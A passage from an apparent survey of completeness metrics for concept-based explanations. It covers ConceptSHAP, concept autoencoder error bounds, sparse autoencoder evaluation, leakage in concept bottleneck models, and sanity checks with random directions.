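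*GCExplainer* (2021) follows similar reasoning for graph neural networks, whose inputs consist of linked points, such as the atoms of a molecule. On a dataset of molecules, the concepts had a completeness of 0.713 and the model an accuracy of 0.869, from which *GCExplainer* concludes that the method needs to look for more concepts. On another dataset, the completeness was 1.000, above the model's accuracy of 0.952. Comparing completeness with accuracy makes sense only if completeness is itself a plain accuracy, without the subtraction and division in Yeh and colleagues' formula. Published completeness scores are therefore not always comparable. *Everybody Needs a Little HELP* (2023) revises the calculation for graphs by predicting a graph's class from all its concepts together instead of from each one separately, which makes it possible to detect combinations like those in the XOR example.

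Other researchers replace the single number with a curve. *FACE* (2025) removes concepts in order of importance, rebuilds the activations from those that remain, and records how quickly accuracy falls. It also adds concepts one by one and records how quickly accuracy rises. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses similar curves for concept bottleneck models, which make their predictions from a layer of concepts. It counts a model as more complete if a few concepts are enough for most of its performance. η measures a different property, because it doesn't depend on how many concepts contribute to the performance. The XOR model has η = 1 with all its concepts, but its accuracy would stay at chance until the last concept was added.

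Some concept bottleneck models have a side channel, a second path to the output that bypasses the concept layer. One completeness score for these models divides the information that the concepts give about the label by the information that the concepts and the input together give about it. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) shows that a high score can be misleading, because the score is 1 whenever the side channel contains only information derived from the concepts, even if nobody can interpret the form in which it is stored. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses Shapley values to measure how much of the predictive power comes from the concepts and how much from the side channel. This method is similar to ConceptSHAP but treats all the concepts as one player.

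Shapley values have also remained popular for ranking individual concepts. *ICON decomposition* (2026) uses them because related concepts often contain the same information. Some other measures give each of these concepts full credit for the shared information, while Shapley values divide the credit evenly. Dividing it can still lower a concept's rank, as the duplicate example showed. *FaCT* (2025) compares importance measures on large sets of concepts shared by many classes and finds that some measures designed for a few concepts per class may not scale well. It didn't test ConceptSHAP, but there is reason to expect the same problem, because the number of subsets grows quickly with the number of concepts.

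The most direct test of ConceptSHAP compares its rankings with known effects. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write interviews with nurses, patients' descriptions of symptoms, and job applicants' statements from lists of concepts such as age, department or dizziness. GPT-4o then rewrote each text with one concept changed, along with any others this would affect. The difference this makes to a classifier's output is the concept's true effect in this setting.

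Toker and colleagues computed ConceptSHAP with TCAV vectors for three language models that they had fine-tuned as classifiers. They measured the share of concept pairs that it put in the right order. A random ranking would get half right. Averaged over the three models, ConceptSHAP scored 44% on the interviews, 33% on the symptoms and 46% on the job applications. The best method overall finds similar texts in which the concept differs and compares the model's predictions on them. Its averages for the same models were 92%, 86% and 85% on the three datasets, in the same order.

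Part of the gap may arise because Toker and colleagues used TCAV vectors instead of the concept search. The two rankings also measure different things. The true effect of a nurse's age, for example, includes its effect through seniority, while ConceptSHAP scores age only by what it adds to the model's accuracy. But people often read a list of important concepts as a list of what would change the model's predictions, and in this test a random order would have worked slightly better for that purpose.

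## Completeness measured against the model's own outputs

The completeness score η depends on how often the concept scores lead to the correct label. A set of concepts can therefore score well without reproducing the model's own predictions.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures and gets pictures 1 to 10 wrong. A reconstruction from concepts gets those ten right but gets pictures 11 to 20 wrong. Both have an accuracy of 0.90, so η = 1, yet they disagree on 20 pictures, the most possible at that accuracy because they must agree wherever both are right. These concepts can't explain any of the model's mistakes, which are often the predictions people most want to understand.

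If the reconstruction were right 92% of the time, the model 90% and chance 2%, η would be (0.92 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 1.02. Even though this score is above 1, the reconstruction and the model would disagree on at least 2% of the pictures.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in ICE by counting how often the reconstruction and the original model choose the same class. They also compare the sizes of the logits. They point out that one could discard the model's last layers and use the reconstruction as the classifier. With 30 or more concepts, accuracy would fall by 2 to 5%, but the explanations would match the classifier in use exactly. This partly answers Rudin's objection to explanations that only approximate a model.

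### Three errors and how they are related

Kůr and colleagues compare outputs directly, with what they call a concept autoencoder. An encoder E turns the activations a(x) into a concept representation v, which contains the amount of each concept, and a decoder D turns v back into activations. Running the head H on these rebuilt activations gives a reconstructed model, H(D(v)).

They define three errors. Each is the root mean square, over all inputs, of the distance between two vectors.

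- Reconstruction error: the distance between the original and the rebuilt activations.
- Fidelity error: the distance between the outputs of the original and the reconstructed model.
- Model completeness error: the distance between the original outputs and the best prediction of them that any function q(v) could make.

The errors satisfy

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

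where L is the head's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the head can magnify a difference between two activation vectors. If L = 3 and two vectors are 0.1 apart, their outputs are at most 0.3 apart.

The left inequality holds because H(D(v)) is a function of v, so the best function of v can't do worse. The right inequality holds because, by the definition of L, the output error on each input is at most L times the error in the activations. Squaring, averaging and taking the square root preserve the inequality.

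Model completeness error can be much smaller than fidelity error if the decoder is poor. For example, if the encoder halves every activation and the decoder doesn't double it, the outputs may be far off even though v contains all the information needed to recover them. Kůr and colleagues allow any function q so that the error depends only on the information the encoder keeps. However, if no two pictures in a finite set have the same v, a lookup table recovers every output and the error is zero, even with a single concept. A meaningful estimate therefore requires fitting q on some pictures and testing it on others.

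Fidelity error can also be large when the predicted classes agree, as when 10 is added to every logit. But a small fidelity error does limit class disagreement. If the model's top logit leads the next by m, the output vector has to move by at least m/√2 before the class changes. With a fidelity error of 1, at most 2% of inputs can both have a lead of 10 or more and change class.

### What the concepts can afford to lose

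A large reconstruction error doesn't imply a large fidelity error, because the reconstruction may lose only information that doesn't affect the head's output. The earlier ICE example used the concept vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For a picture with activations (1.5, 0.5, 2), the best amounts of these concepts are 1 and 2, which rebuild the activations as (1, 1, 2), at a distance of 0.71 from the original. If the head is linear, the effect on the logit depends on its weights θ, and L is the length of θ.

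| θ | Original logit | Rebuilt logit | Error | L × 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| (2, 0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.58 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The concepts do not preserve the difference between the first two activations. The head in the top row adds these activations, so losing their difference has no effect. The head in the bottom row uses only their difference, and its error equals the bound.

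The same thing happens in language models. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) notes that sparse autoencoders trained end to end on the model's outputs generally have a high reconstruction error but little effect on those outputs.

Kůr and colleagues tested how loose the bound is on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They fitted PCA, non-negative factorisation, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, each with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. For each of three random seeds, they fitted the methods on half of 25,000 pictures and measured errors on the other half. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was 25 to 27% of the bound. At an earlier point, where the activations still form a grid of 49 positions, it was 9 to 11%.

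The choice of method and the number of concepts made little difference. The reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions to which the head is insensitive, whereas L describes the head's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction. On the grid, the head also averages over the 49 positions, so errors at different positions partly cancel. Someone who used the bound to judge sets of concepts would therefore reject many that are good enough. Running the head and measuring the fidelity error makes more sense and takes little extra work.

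New heads trained on the concept representations lowered the error by at most about 9% compared with the original head. Keeping the head fixed therefore made little difference in this test, although a better head than the ones tried might exist, and all the original heads were linear.

### Contributions to one prediction

These errors describe a whole set of concepts, but a user may also want to know how much each concept contributed to one logit. We need a baseline, which is the reconstructed model's output when every concept is zero, and a rule for computing the contributions. Kůr and colleagues consider three:

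- Insertion: add one concept to the baseline and record how much the output rises.
- Occlusion: set one concept to zero, keep the others, and record how much the output falls.
- Gradient-times-input: multiply the slope of the output in a concept's amount by that amount.

The attribution error is the root-mean-square difference between the original logit and the baseline plus all the contributions. The additivity error compares the same sum with the reconstructed model's logit. Going from the original logit to the reconstructed one, and from there to the sum, gives

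attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error.

The additivity error vanishes if the decoder and the head are both affine, meaning that each computes weighted sums plus constants. The reconstructed logit then has the form

b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ,

where b is the baseline. Inserting concept i adds w_i v_i, occluding it removes w_i v_i, and its slope is w_i, so gradient-times-input also gives w_i v_i. The three rules agree, and the contributions sum exactly to the reconstructed logit.

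ICE meets this condition when it explains a logit from the last convolutional layer. Its encoder isn't affine, because it searches for the best non-negative amounts, but the condition depends only on the decoder and the head. ICE averages each concept's amount over the positions in the picture and multiplies the average by a fixed weight. In the example with θ = (2, 0, −1), the concepts have weights of 2 and −1 and amounts of 1 and 2, so they contribute 2 and −2. These contributions add up to the rebuilt logit of 0, but the original logit is 1. The additivity error is therefore zero, and the whole attribution error comes from the reconstruction.

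This error can be serious in practice, even when the contributions sum perfectly to the reconstructed logit. In the ResNet-50 tests with affine decoders, the additivity error was below 0.00002, while the fidelity error for the predicted class's logit was about 6. Raising one logit by 6 multiplies the odds of its class against any other by about 400. Kůr and colleagues used at most 50 concepts for all 1,000 classes, whereas ICE fits separate concepts for each class, so ICE may do better.

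### When the contributions don't add up

The rules can disagree when the head is nonlinear, as it usually is when it follows an earlier layer. Suppose the reconstructed output is v₁v₂ and both concepts have an amount of 1, so the output is 1 and the baseline is 0. Neither concept has an effect alone, so insertion gives each a contribution of 0. Removing either one lowers the output to 0, so occlusion gives each a contribution of 1, as does gradient-times-input. The contributions therefore sum to 0 or 2, although the output is 1. Shapley values would give each concept ½ and always sum to the reconstructed output, but they take much more computation. Softmax is also nonlinear, so contributions that add up for a logit generally don't add up for a probability.

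Kůr and colleagues prove that the additivity error is at most

M × √(average of ‖v‖⁴),

where M limits how fast the slopes of the reconstructed output can change. The proof compares this output with a straight-line approximation. For one input, the approximation misses the output by at most (M/2)‖v‖², and the contributions together miss their straight-line values by at most the same amount. In the example, M = 1 and ‖v‖² = 2, so the bound is 2, while the actual error is 1 for all three rules.

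The bound was far too loose to be useful for the ResNet-50. With the nonlinear decoder, the estimated limit on the attribution error was between about 1,700 and 2,700, several hundred times the actual error. These limits are also uncertain. The decoder contains ReLUs, whose slope changes abruptly, so a finite M may not exist. Kůr and colleagues estimated M from pairs of nearby concept representations and acknowledge that the true value could be higher.

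Gradient-times-input had an additivity error of at most 0.25, but with 50 concepts the error was as high as 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion. Gradient-times-input's error is probably small because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so multiplying gradients by concept amounts misses only the constant terms. Adding concepts reduced the fidelity error but made insertion and occlusion less additive.

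### Rebuilding the activations exactly

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) remove the reconstruction error. They let a concept cover several directions instead of one, and find these directions by grouping activation vectors that can be written as combinations of a few others in the same group, then applying PCA to each group. They add one more component, the orthogonal complement, which contains everything at right angles to all the concepts. Every activation vector is then exactly the sum of its parts, and with a linear head the contributions of the parts sum to the original logit, apart from the bias.

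The split is unique only if no concept's directions can be written as a combination of the other concepts' directions. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two concepts overlap, but this isn't quite enough. No two of the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) overlap, yet (1, 1) can be written either as the third direction or as the sum of the first two.

Counting the complement as a part guarantees an exact sum, but the complement may account for most of that sum. In the example with θ = (2, 0, −1), the two concepts contribute 2 and −2, and the complement contributes 1. The sum is now the correct logit of 1, but the two concepts' contributions cancel, so all of it comes from the complement, which has no concept attached.

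Vielhaben and colleagues measure completeness by the share of the squared length of θ that the concepts cover:

η = 1 − ‖θ⊥‖²/‖θ‖²,

where θ⊥ is the part of θ in the complement. Here θ⊥ = (1, −1, 0), so η = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The score requires no labels or test pictures, but it doesn't show what share of a particular logit the concepts explain, as this example makes clear. It also can't be compared with the accuracy-based η.

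Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until the score reached 0.5, which leaves half of the squared weight in the complement. For one photograph of a police van, the concepts included the windows and livery, the blue lights and the tyres. All the concepts raised the logit, and only the complement, which was mostly background, lowered it. Reporting the complement's contribution with those of the concepts lets the reader see how much the concepts leave out.

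### How researchers score sparse autoencoders

For sparse autoencoders on language models, researchers usually report both the reconstruction error in the activations and the effect of that error on the model's predictions. They measure the reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activations, so 0 is perfect.

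In *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) stress that this fraction doesn't reflect how errors affect the output. They found similar fractions at different places in the network, but rebuilding the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, consistently damaged the predictions more than rebuilding what an individual part of a layer adds to it.

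The fraction of variance explained can also be high because one direction dominates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten language models in which a few activations are far larger than the rest. These activations put 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction, which an autoencoder can reconstruct almost perfectly. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models, the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction ranged from 12 to 33%. For the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, that share was about 2.1 times the unexplained share of the total variance.

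If the dominant direction has a share w of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it perfectly, the fractional error in the other directions is 1/(1 − w) times the reported one. With w = 0.9, a reported error of 2% means an error of 20% in the other directions. The inequality for fidelity error depends on the absolute size of the reconstruction error, so dividing by a very large variance improves the score without making the outputs more faithful. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which reduced the error in the other directions by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

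The effect on predictions is usually reported as loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

(loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activations)/(loss with zeros − original loss),

where the loss is the cross-entropy for the true next token, and "with zeros" means replacing all the activations by zero. The formula has the same shape as Yeh and colleagues' η, with zeros in the role of chance.

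Recent scores are high. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports values of about 0.94 to 0.98 for autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small language model. But replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the original loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12, a reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.2 still recovers 98%. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report that their autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but that GPT-4 running on the reconstructed activations predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

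Loss recovered has the same gap as η, because it compares predictions with the true next token, not with the original model's predictions. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 1.03 on a small Llama model. Rebuilding the activations lowered the loss by 0.20, while a standard autoencoder raised it by 0.10. A reconstruction that matched the original model's outputs exactly would score 1, so a score of 1.03 means the outputs changed.

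Zeng and colleagues argue that their method removes parts of the activations that are irrelevant to the prediction. But for each token, the method uses the true next token to choose which of nine layers to rebuild, so the choice can carry information about the true next token. In principle, a choice among nine options could lower the loss by up to ln 9, or about 2.2, so the gain of 0.20 could come from this information.

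The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a better counterpart to fidelity error. It measures how far the reconstructed model's probabilities for all next tokens are from the original model's. Gao and colleagues report it alongside the loss, and McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their autoencoders to reduce both the divergence and the reconstruction error. Including the divergence directs training towards the errors that change the model's outputs.

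Perfect scores on all these measures would not show that an autoencoder had found meaningful concepts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active entry at a time could rebuild every activation vector perfectly by giving each its own direction. Kůr and colleagues' three errors would then all be zero, but the directions would just be a list of inputs. In tests of more than 200 autoencoders, Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka design rebuilt activations slightly worse than the others but kept different concepts apart much better.

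## How a complete set of concepts can still mislead

Being able to recover a network's predictions from a few concept scores doesn't by itself show that the network recognises those concepts and bases its decisions on them. We could choose concept vectors without looking at the network's behaviour and still get a high completeness score.

### Directions that mean nothing

The coordinate axes of a layer are one example. Suppose a layer has 512 activations for each part of an image, none of them negative because they come out of a ReLU. If we use the 512 axes as concept vectors and set the threshold β to zero, the concept scores are the activations scaled to length 1. We lose only the original length of each part's activation vector, so the completeness score should be close to 1. But these concepts explain nothing, because their scores only copy the activations.

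A set of random directions can also be complete. Almost any 512 random vectors are linearly independent, so their inner products with the activations determine the activations exactly. The threshold would discard the negative products, but adding the opposite of each vector to the set preserves that information. The activations can then be reconstructed exactly, so Kůr and colleagues' three errors can all be zero, regardless of what the directions mean.

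A much smaller set can also be trivial. The last layer of a classifier for 50 animals has 50 weight vectors, whose inner products with the activations are the logits, apart from the biases. These vectors would make an almost complete set, but they would explain why a picture was classified as a zebra only by its looking like a zebra. The coherence term in Yeh and colleagues' search wouldn't rule them out, because the pictures closest to the zebra vector would mostly show zebras. The concepts they found for the animal photographs were more informative, since several, such as grass, matter for more than one animal. We know this from looking at the image patches, since the completeness score doesn't measure how informative the concepts are.

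Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set of concepts is very complete but makes no sense to people, the network may rely on other concepts that are hard to explain. The set may also be complete because it has enough directions, whatever they are. We can compare its completeness score with that of the same number of random vectors to tell how much the choice of concepts matters.

### Random phrases as concepts

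*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) makes this kind of comparison using CLIP, which maps images and texts to vectors in a shared 512-dimensional space. Each concept is a phrase, and its score for an image is the cosine similarity between the phrase vector and the image vector. A linear layer predicts the class from these scores. The paper compares phrases that a language model wrote for the task with random phrases from a dictionary. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

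| Images | Phrases | Random phrases | Chosen phrases | Full CLIP vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 77.5 |
| UCF-101 (101 actions) | 202 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 95.0 |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 71.7 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 400 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 75.3 |

If we apply the completeness formula to the CIFAR-10 results, with the full CLIP vector as the model, the random phrases score 0.94 and the chosen ones 0.96. Each phrase gives one weighted sum of the vector's 512 numbers, and 60 such sums keep enough information to separate ten very different classes. The choice of phrases matters much more on the bird photographs, perhaps because similar species differ in only a few directions, which random phrases mostly miss.

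Concept names can mislead even when someone has chosen the phrases for the task. For one picture of a cat, the linear model's most active concepts included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". Wang and Paschke address this with a decision tree that first separates animals from vehicles and uses only a few phrases at each branch. On CIFAR-10, the tree reached 91.6% accuracy with chosen phrases but only 76.5% with random ones.

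This larger gap shows that the tree's accuracy depends on which phrases it uses. Some of the gap arises because each branch has fewer phrases, and a few random directions carry little information in any model. The gap doesn't show that the phrases describe the picture, since the tree activated "orange streaks" for a belted kingfisher that had none.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A language model usually writes the descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's directions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good description rules out a meaningless direction. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 directions from each autoencoder and used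 each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the direction.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, and the score fell almost to chance. By contrast, a network with random weights starts from the same vector whenever it receives the same word, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to that word. A description such as "the word 'river'" is then correct, but we can't learn anything from it about what the network learned.

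In trained networks, though, the directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect from more abstract features, while in random networks they mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. Among the smaller models, random networks also had clearly lower description scores. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average description score can't show that sparse autoencoders have learned something from trained networks, not that they learn nothing.

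In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In their most direct test, they fixed all 73,728 concept vectors at random values and trained only the rest. On Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoder still explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. In another test, they picked the single direction that best detected a known property, such as a text's sentiment or programming language. The random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as the trained ones. With so many directions to choose from, some will match a property by chance.

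Their most striking results come from vectors that could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These autoencoders explained 79% of the variance, and their descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 after full training. This limit still leaves considerable room for learning. A vector can turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was at right angles to it, whereas two random vectors in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The completely fixed vectors are therefore the better control, and training clearly improves reconstruction compared with them.

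### Names that depend on the examples

A direction that the network did learn may still have the wrong name, because replacing a single example can change a concept vector. In the necktie example, the striped ties had activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), the plain ones had (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the vector for "striped" was (1, 1)/√2. If we replace the second striped tie with one whose activations are (3, 0), subtracting the average of the plain ties from that of the striped ones gives the direction (1, 0). The TCAV score for the original four ties then rises from 0.75 to 1, although neither the network nor those ties have changed. A classifier with the widest margin would still give (1, 1)/√2, so two common ways of computing the vector give different results for the same examples.

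In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained trained networks using different collections of concept-labelled images and got very different explanations. The labelled concepts were also often harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. If we can detect zebras in the activations more reliably than stripes, it is doubtful that the network recognises zebras by first detecting stripes, although the stripe detector might have had too few examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn, and no more than 32 of them, because people found longer explanations much less useful. Yeh and colleagues' set for the animal photographs had 53 concepts.

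A model that predicts a concept accurately may be responding to something other than that concept. *CBM-Bench* tested this on models trained to predict named concepts, such as the parts and colours of a bird. Most models got at least 95% of the concept labels right, but when the researchers made a heat map for each concept, only 26 to 40% of the map lay on the correct part of the bird. On two datasets with other labelled object parts, the share was below 20%. These figures depend on the heat map method, and another method put 53 to 68% of the map on the correct part of the bird. High concept accuracy can also be misleading when a concept is rare. If a part appears in 5% of pictures, a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time.

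A second test in *CBM-Bench* uses synthetic birds with one attribute replaced by another, instead of heat maps. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34% of cases and recognised that the old one was missing in 50 to 61%. This suggests that they had partly learned to recognise the species and then predict its usual attributes. A score labelled as a wing colour may therefore reflect the species more than the wing.

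### How a concept score can contain the answer

The models in these tests are concept bottleneck models. Such a model computes a score for each of a fixed list of named concepts and then predicts the class from these scores alone. Its training images have labels for both the concepts and the class, and training often minimises the two losses together:

λ × concept loss + class loss.

The class prediction depends only on the concept scores, but the model can also use those scores to store other information, which researchers call leakage. For example, scores of 0.1 and 0.4 both mean "probably absent", and the model can use the difference between them to encode something other than the concept.

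For example, suppose a model should flag an X-ray if it shows a fracture, a tumour or both, and that all four combinations are equally common. The model gives these scores for "fracture":

| Fracture | Tumour | Correct answer | Score for "fracture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | don't flag | 0.1 |
| no | yes | flag | 0.4 |
| yes | no | flag | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | flag | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the fracture score is always right. But the rest of the model can flag every X-ray with a fracture score above 0.25, without using the tumour score. Suppose a doctor looks at an X-ray that shows only a tumour and sets the fracture score to 0 to confirm that there is no fracture. The correction is accurate, but it removes the flag. The score of 0.4 adds to the concept loss, but with a small λ it may still reduce the total loss by lowering the class loss.

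*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the correct answer has an uncertainty of 0.81 bits. Knowing whether there is a fracture removes 0.31 bits, and knowing the model's fracture score removes all 0.81. The leakage for this concept is the extra reduction from the score, divided by the total uncertainty, or (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62.

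Parisini and colleagues also trained pairs of models that looked equally good by the usual measures. On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, models with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, the first model was as accurate as a classifier trained directly on the true concepts, while the second was 67 percentage points less accurate. Across eight datasets, the correlation between leakage and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

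In the X-ray example, the true concepts determine the answer. When they don't, leakage can account for most of a model's accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the class. A model with graded concept scores still classified the data accurately, but with yes-or-no scores its accuracy fell to about chance (0.5).

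*CBM-Bench* found an effect of similar size in photographs of 158 kinds of object, with labels for only 40 parts. A classifier that received the true part labels reached about 12% accuracy. Concept bottleneck models with yes-or-no scores reached 9 to 10%, while those with graded scores or vectors reached 71 to 75%, close to an ordinary network's 77%. With the ordinary network as the reference in the completeness formula, the graded scores of a standard concept bottleneck model have a completeness of 0.92, and the true part labels have 0.15. Someone who saw only the 0.92 would think that the 40 parts explain nearly everything.

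Yeh and colleagues' concept scores also take a range of values above the threshold, so their completeness score can include this kind of leakage. One could check for it by having people label each concept as present or absent and computing the completeness of those labels.

Leakage per concept can look small even when the total is large. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.05 per concept for a standard concept bottleneck model and about 0.10 for two designs with richer concept representations. With 40 concepts, an average of 0.05 adds up to twice the information about the class, so the concepts could together leak all of it if each leaked a different part.

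### When leakage is useful

The usual remedy for leakage is to pass only yes-or-no values to the last part of the model. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised bottleneck. This remedy removes nearly all the leakage in *CBM-Bench*'s tests, but accuracy can collapse if the list of concepts is too short, as the 158-class results show.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage can't be accurate. On this view, the model should still let people improve its predictions by correcting its concepts. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong class predictions after all the concepts have been set to their true values.

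In one experiment, models classified bird species using only 22 concepts. A model without leakage was 47.6% accurate. A second model, which also had 500 activations with no concept labels and was trained with the added loss term, was 73.3% accurate. It predicted the concepts about as well as the first model and improved when people supplied the correct concept values. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the second model's five largest weights were also among the first model's top five, nearly the same overlap as between two training runs of the first model. Without the loss term, the overlap fell to 2.0.

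This is good evidence that a model can have leakage and still respond to its concepts, but it doesn't show that the 22 concepts explain the predictions. The additional 26 percentage points come from unnamed activations, and the 517 smaller weights could together outweigh the top five. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that the model without leakage doesn't offer a better one. This seems right as long as users can see how much of a prediction the named concepts leave unexplained.

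### Two complete sets for one network

Even when every concept in a complete set has a sensible name, another set may be just as complete and suggest a different explanation. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 if a picture contains stripes and −1 if it doesn't, and the second does the same for grass. All four combinations are equally common, and the network answers "zebra" exactly when there are stripes.

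The obvious concept vectors are (1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1) for grass. Together they have a completeness of 1, and ConceptSHAP gives all the credit to stripes. But we could also use (1, 1)/√2, which responds most to stripes with grass, and (1, −1)/√2, which responds most to stripes without grass. After thresholding, the network's answer is "zebra" exactly when one of these two concepts has a score above zero, so this set also has a completeness of 1. Either concept alone gives an accuracy of 0.75, which is a completeness of 0.5, so each gets half the credit. Someone who looked at the pictures closest to (1, 1)/√2 would see stripes on grass and might conclude that the network uses the grass.

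The coherence term in Yeh and colleagues' search would favour this second set, the mixed concepts. The term is higher when concept vectors are closer to their K nearest image parts. If we treat each picture as one part, their rule sets K to a quarter of the pictures, and the average similarity is 1 for the mixed concepts and 0.71 for the pure ones. If K were half the pictures, the mixed concepts would score 0.5 and the pure ones still 0.71, so the search would favour the pure set. The explanation we get therefore depends on K, which has nothing to do with the network.

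Yeh and colleagues cite a 2019 result that no method can find meaningful hidden factors without supervision or further assumptions, but argue that their search gets indirect supervision from the classifier. That supervision helps exclude concepts that don't matter for the prediction, but it can't distinguish between two sets of concepts that predict equally well.

Sparse autoencoders use a different assumption, that only a few concepts are active at once. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether this is enough to find the right directions. They made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, one design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. Three others found almost none, even though they explained about two thirds of the variance. With more realistic frequencies, all four designs explained 71%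 of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found only 7 to 9%, mostly the most common ones. The explained variance therefore couldn't be used to tell which autoencoder had found the most true directions.

Repeated training can also give different results. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders were very sensitive to their settings and random starting values. One of these, a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. It therefore makes sense to repeat a search and put the most trust in the concepts that recur. Recurrence isn't proof, though, since the coherence term in the zebra example would favour the same mixed concepts every time.

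### Enough to predict, but not used

A concept can be unique, correctly named and complete without having any effect on the prediction. Suppose that a network has one activation for stripes and one for grass, and that its logit for "zebra" is twice the stripes activation. If every zebra in the data stands on grass and no other animal does, the two activations are always equal, so grass alone has a completeness of 1 even though the network doesn't use it. Keeping the network's own head doesn't prevent this, because the map g can recover the stripes activation from the grass activation before the head receives it.

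Grass is enough to predict the network's answer on pictures like these, which is all that Yeh and colleagues' definition requires. It isn't enough for a zebra on sand, which the network would recognise but a prediction from the grass reconstruction would miss. To find out whether the network uses grass, we have to change the second activation and run the original head without g. The logit stays the same, so the network doesn't use grass.

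In real networks, it is harder to change one concept without changing others. The RAVEL benchmark tests whether an autoencoder's directions allow such edits. Given a sentence about Paris, the researchers replace some of the entries for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the language model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

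Korznikov and colleagues found that fully trained autoencoders scored between 0.72 and 0.74. Autoencoders with fixed random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62, while those with directions kept near their random starting points scored up to 0.78. Training therefore helps, but a good score doesn't show that each direction is a separate concept. The test involves learning which of the many thousands of entries to replace, and a large group of meaningless directions can together produce a precise edit. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders.

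Changing the input instead of the activations avoids unnatural activations, but it may change other things along with the concept. The phrases that Yeh and colleagues added to film reviews, for example, may have changed more than the concept. Toker and colleagues limit this problem by rewriting texts so that only the concept and whatever depends on it change.

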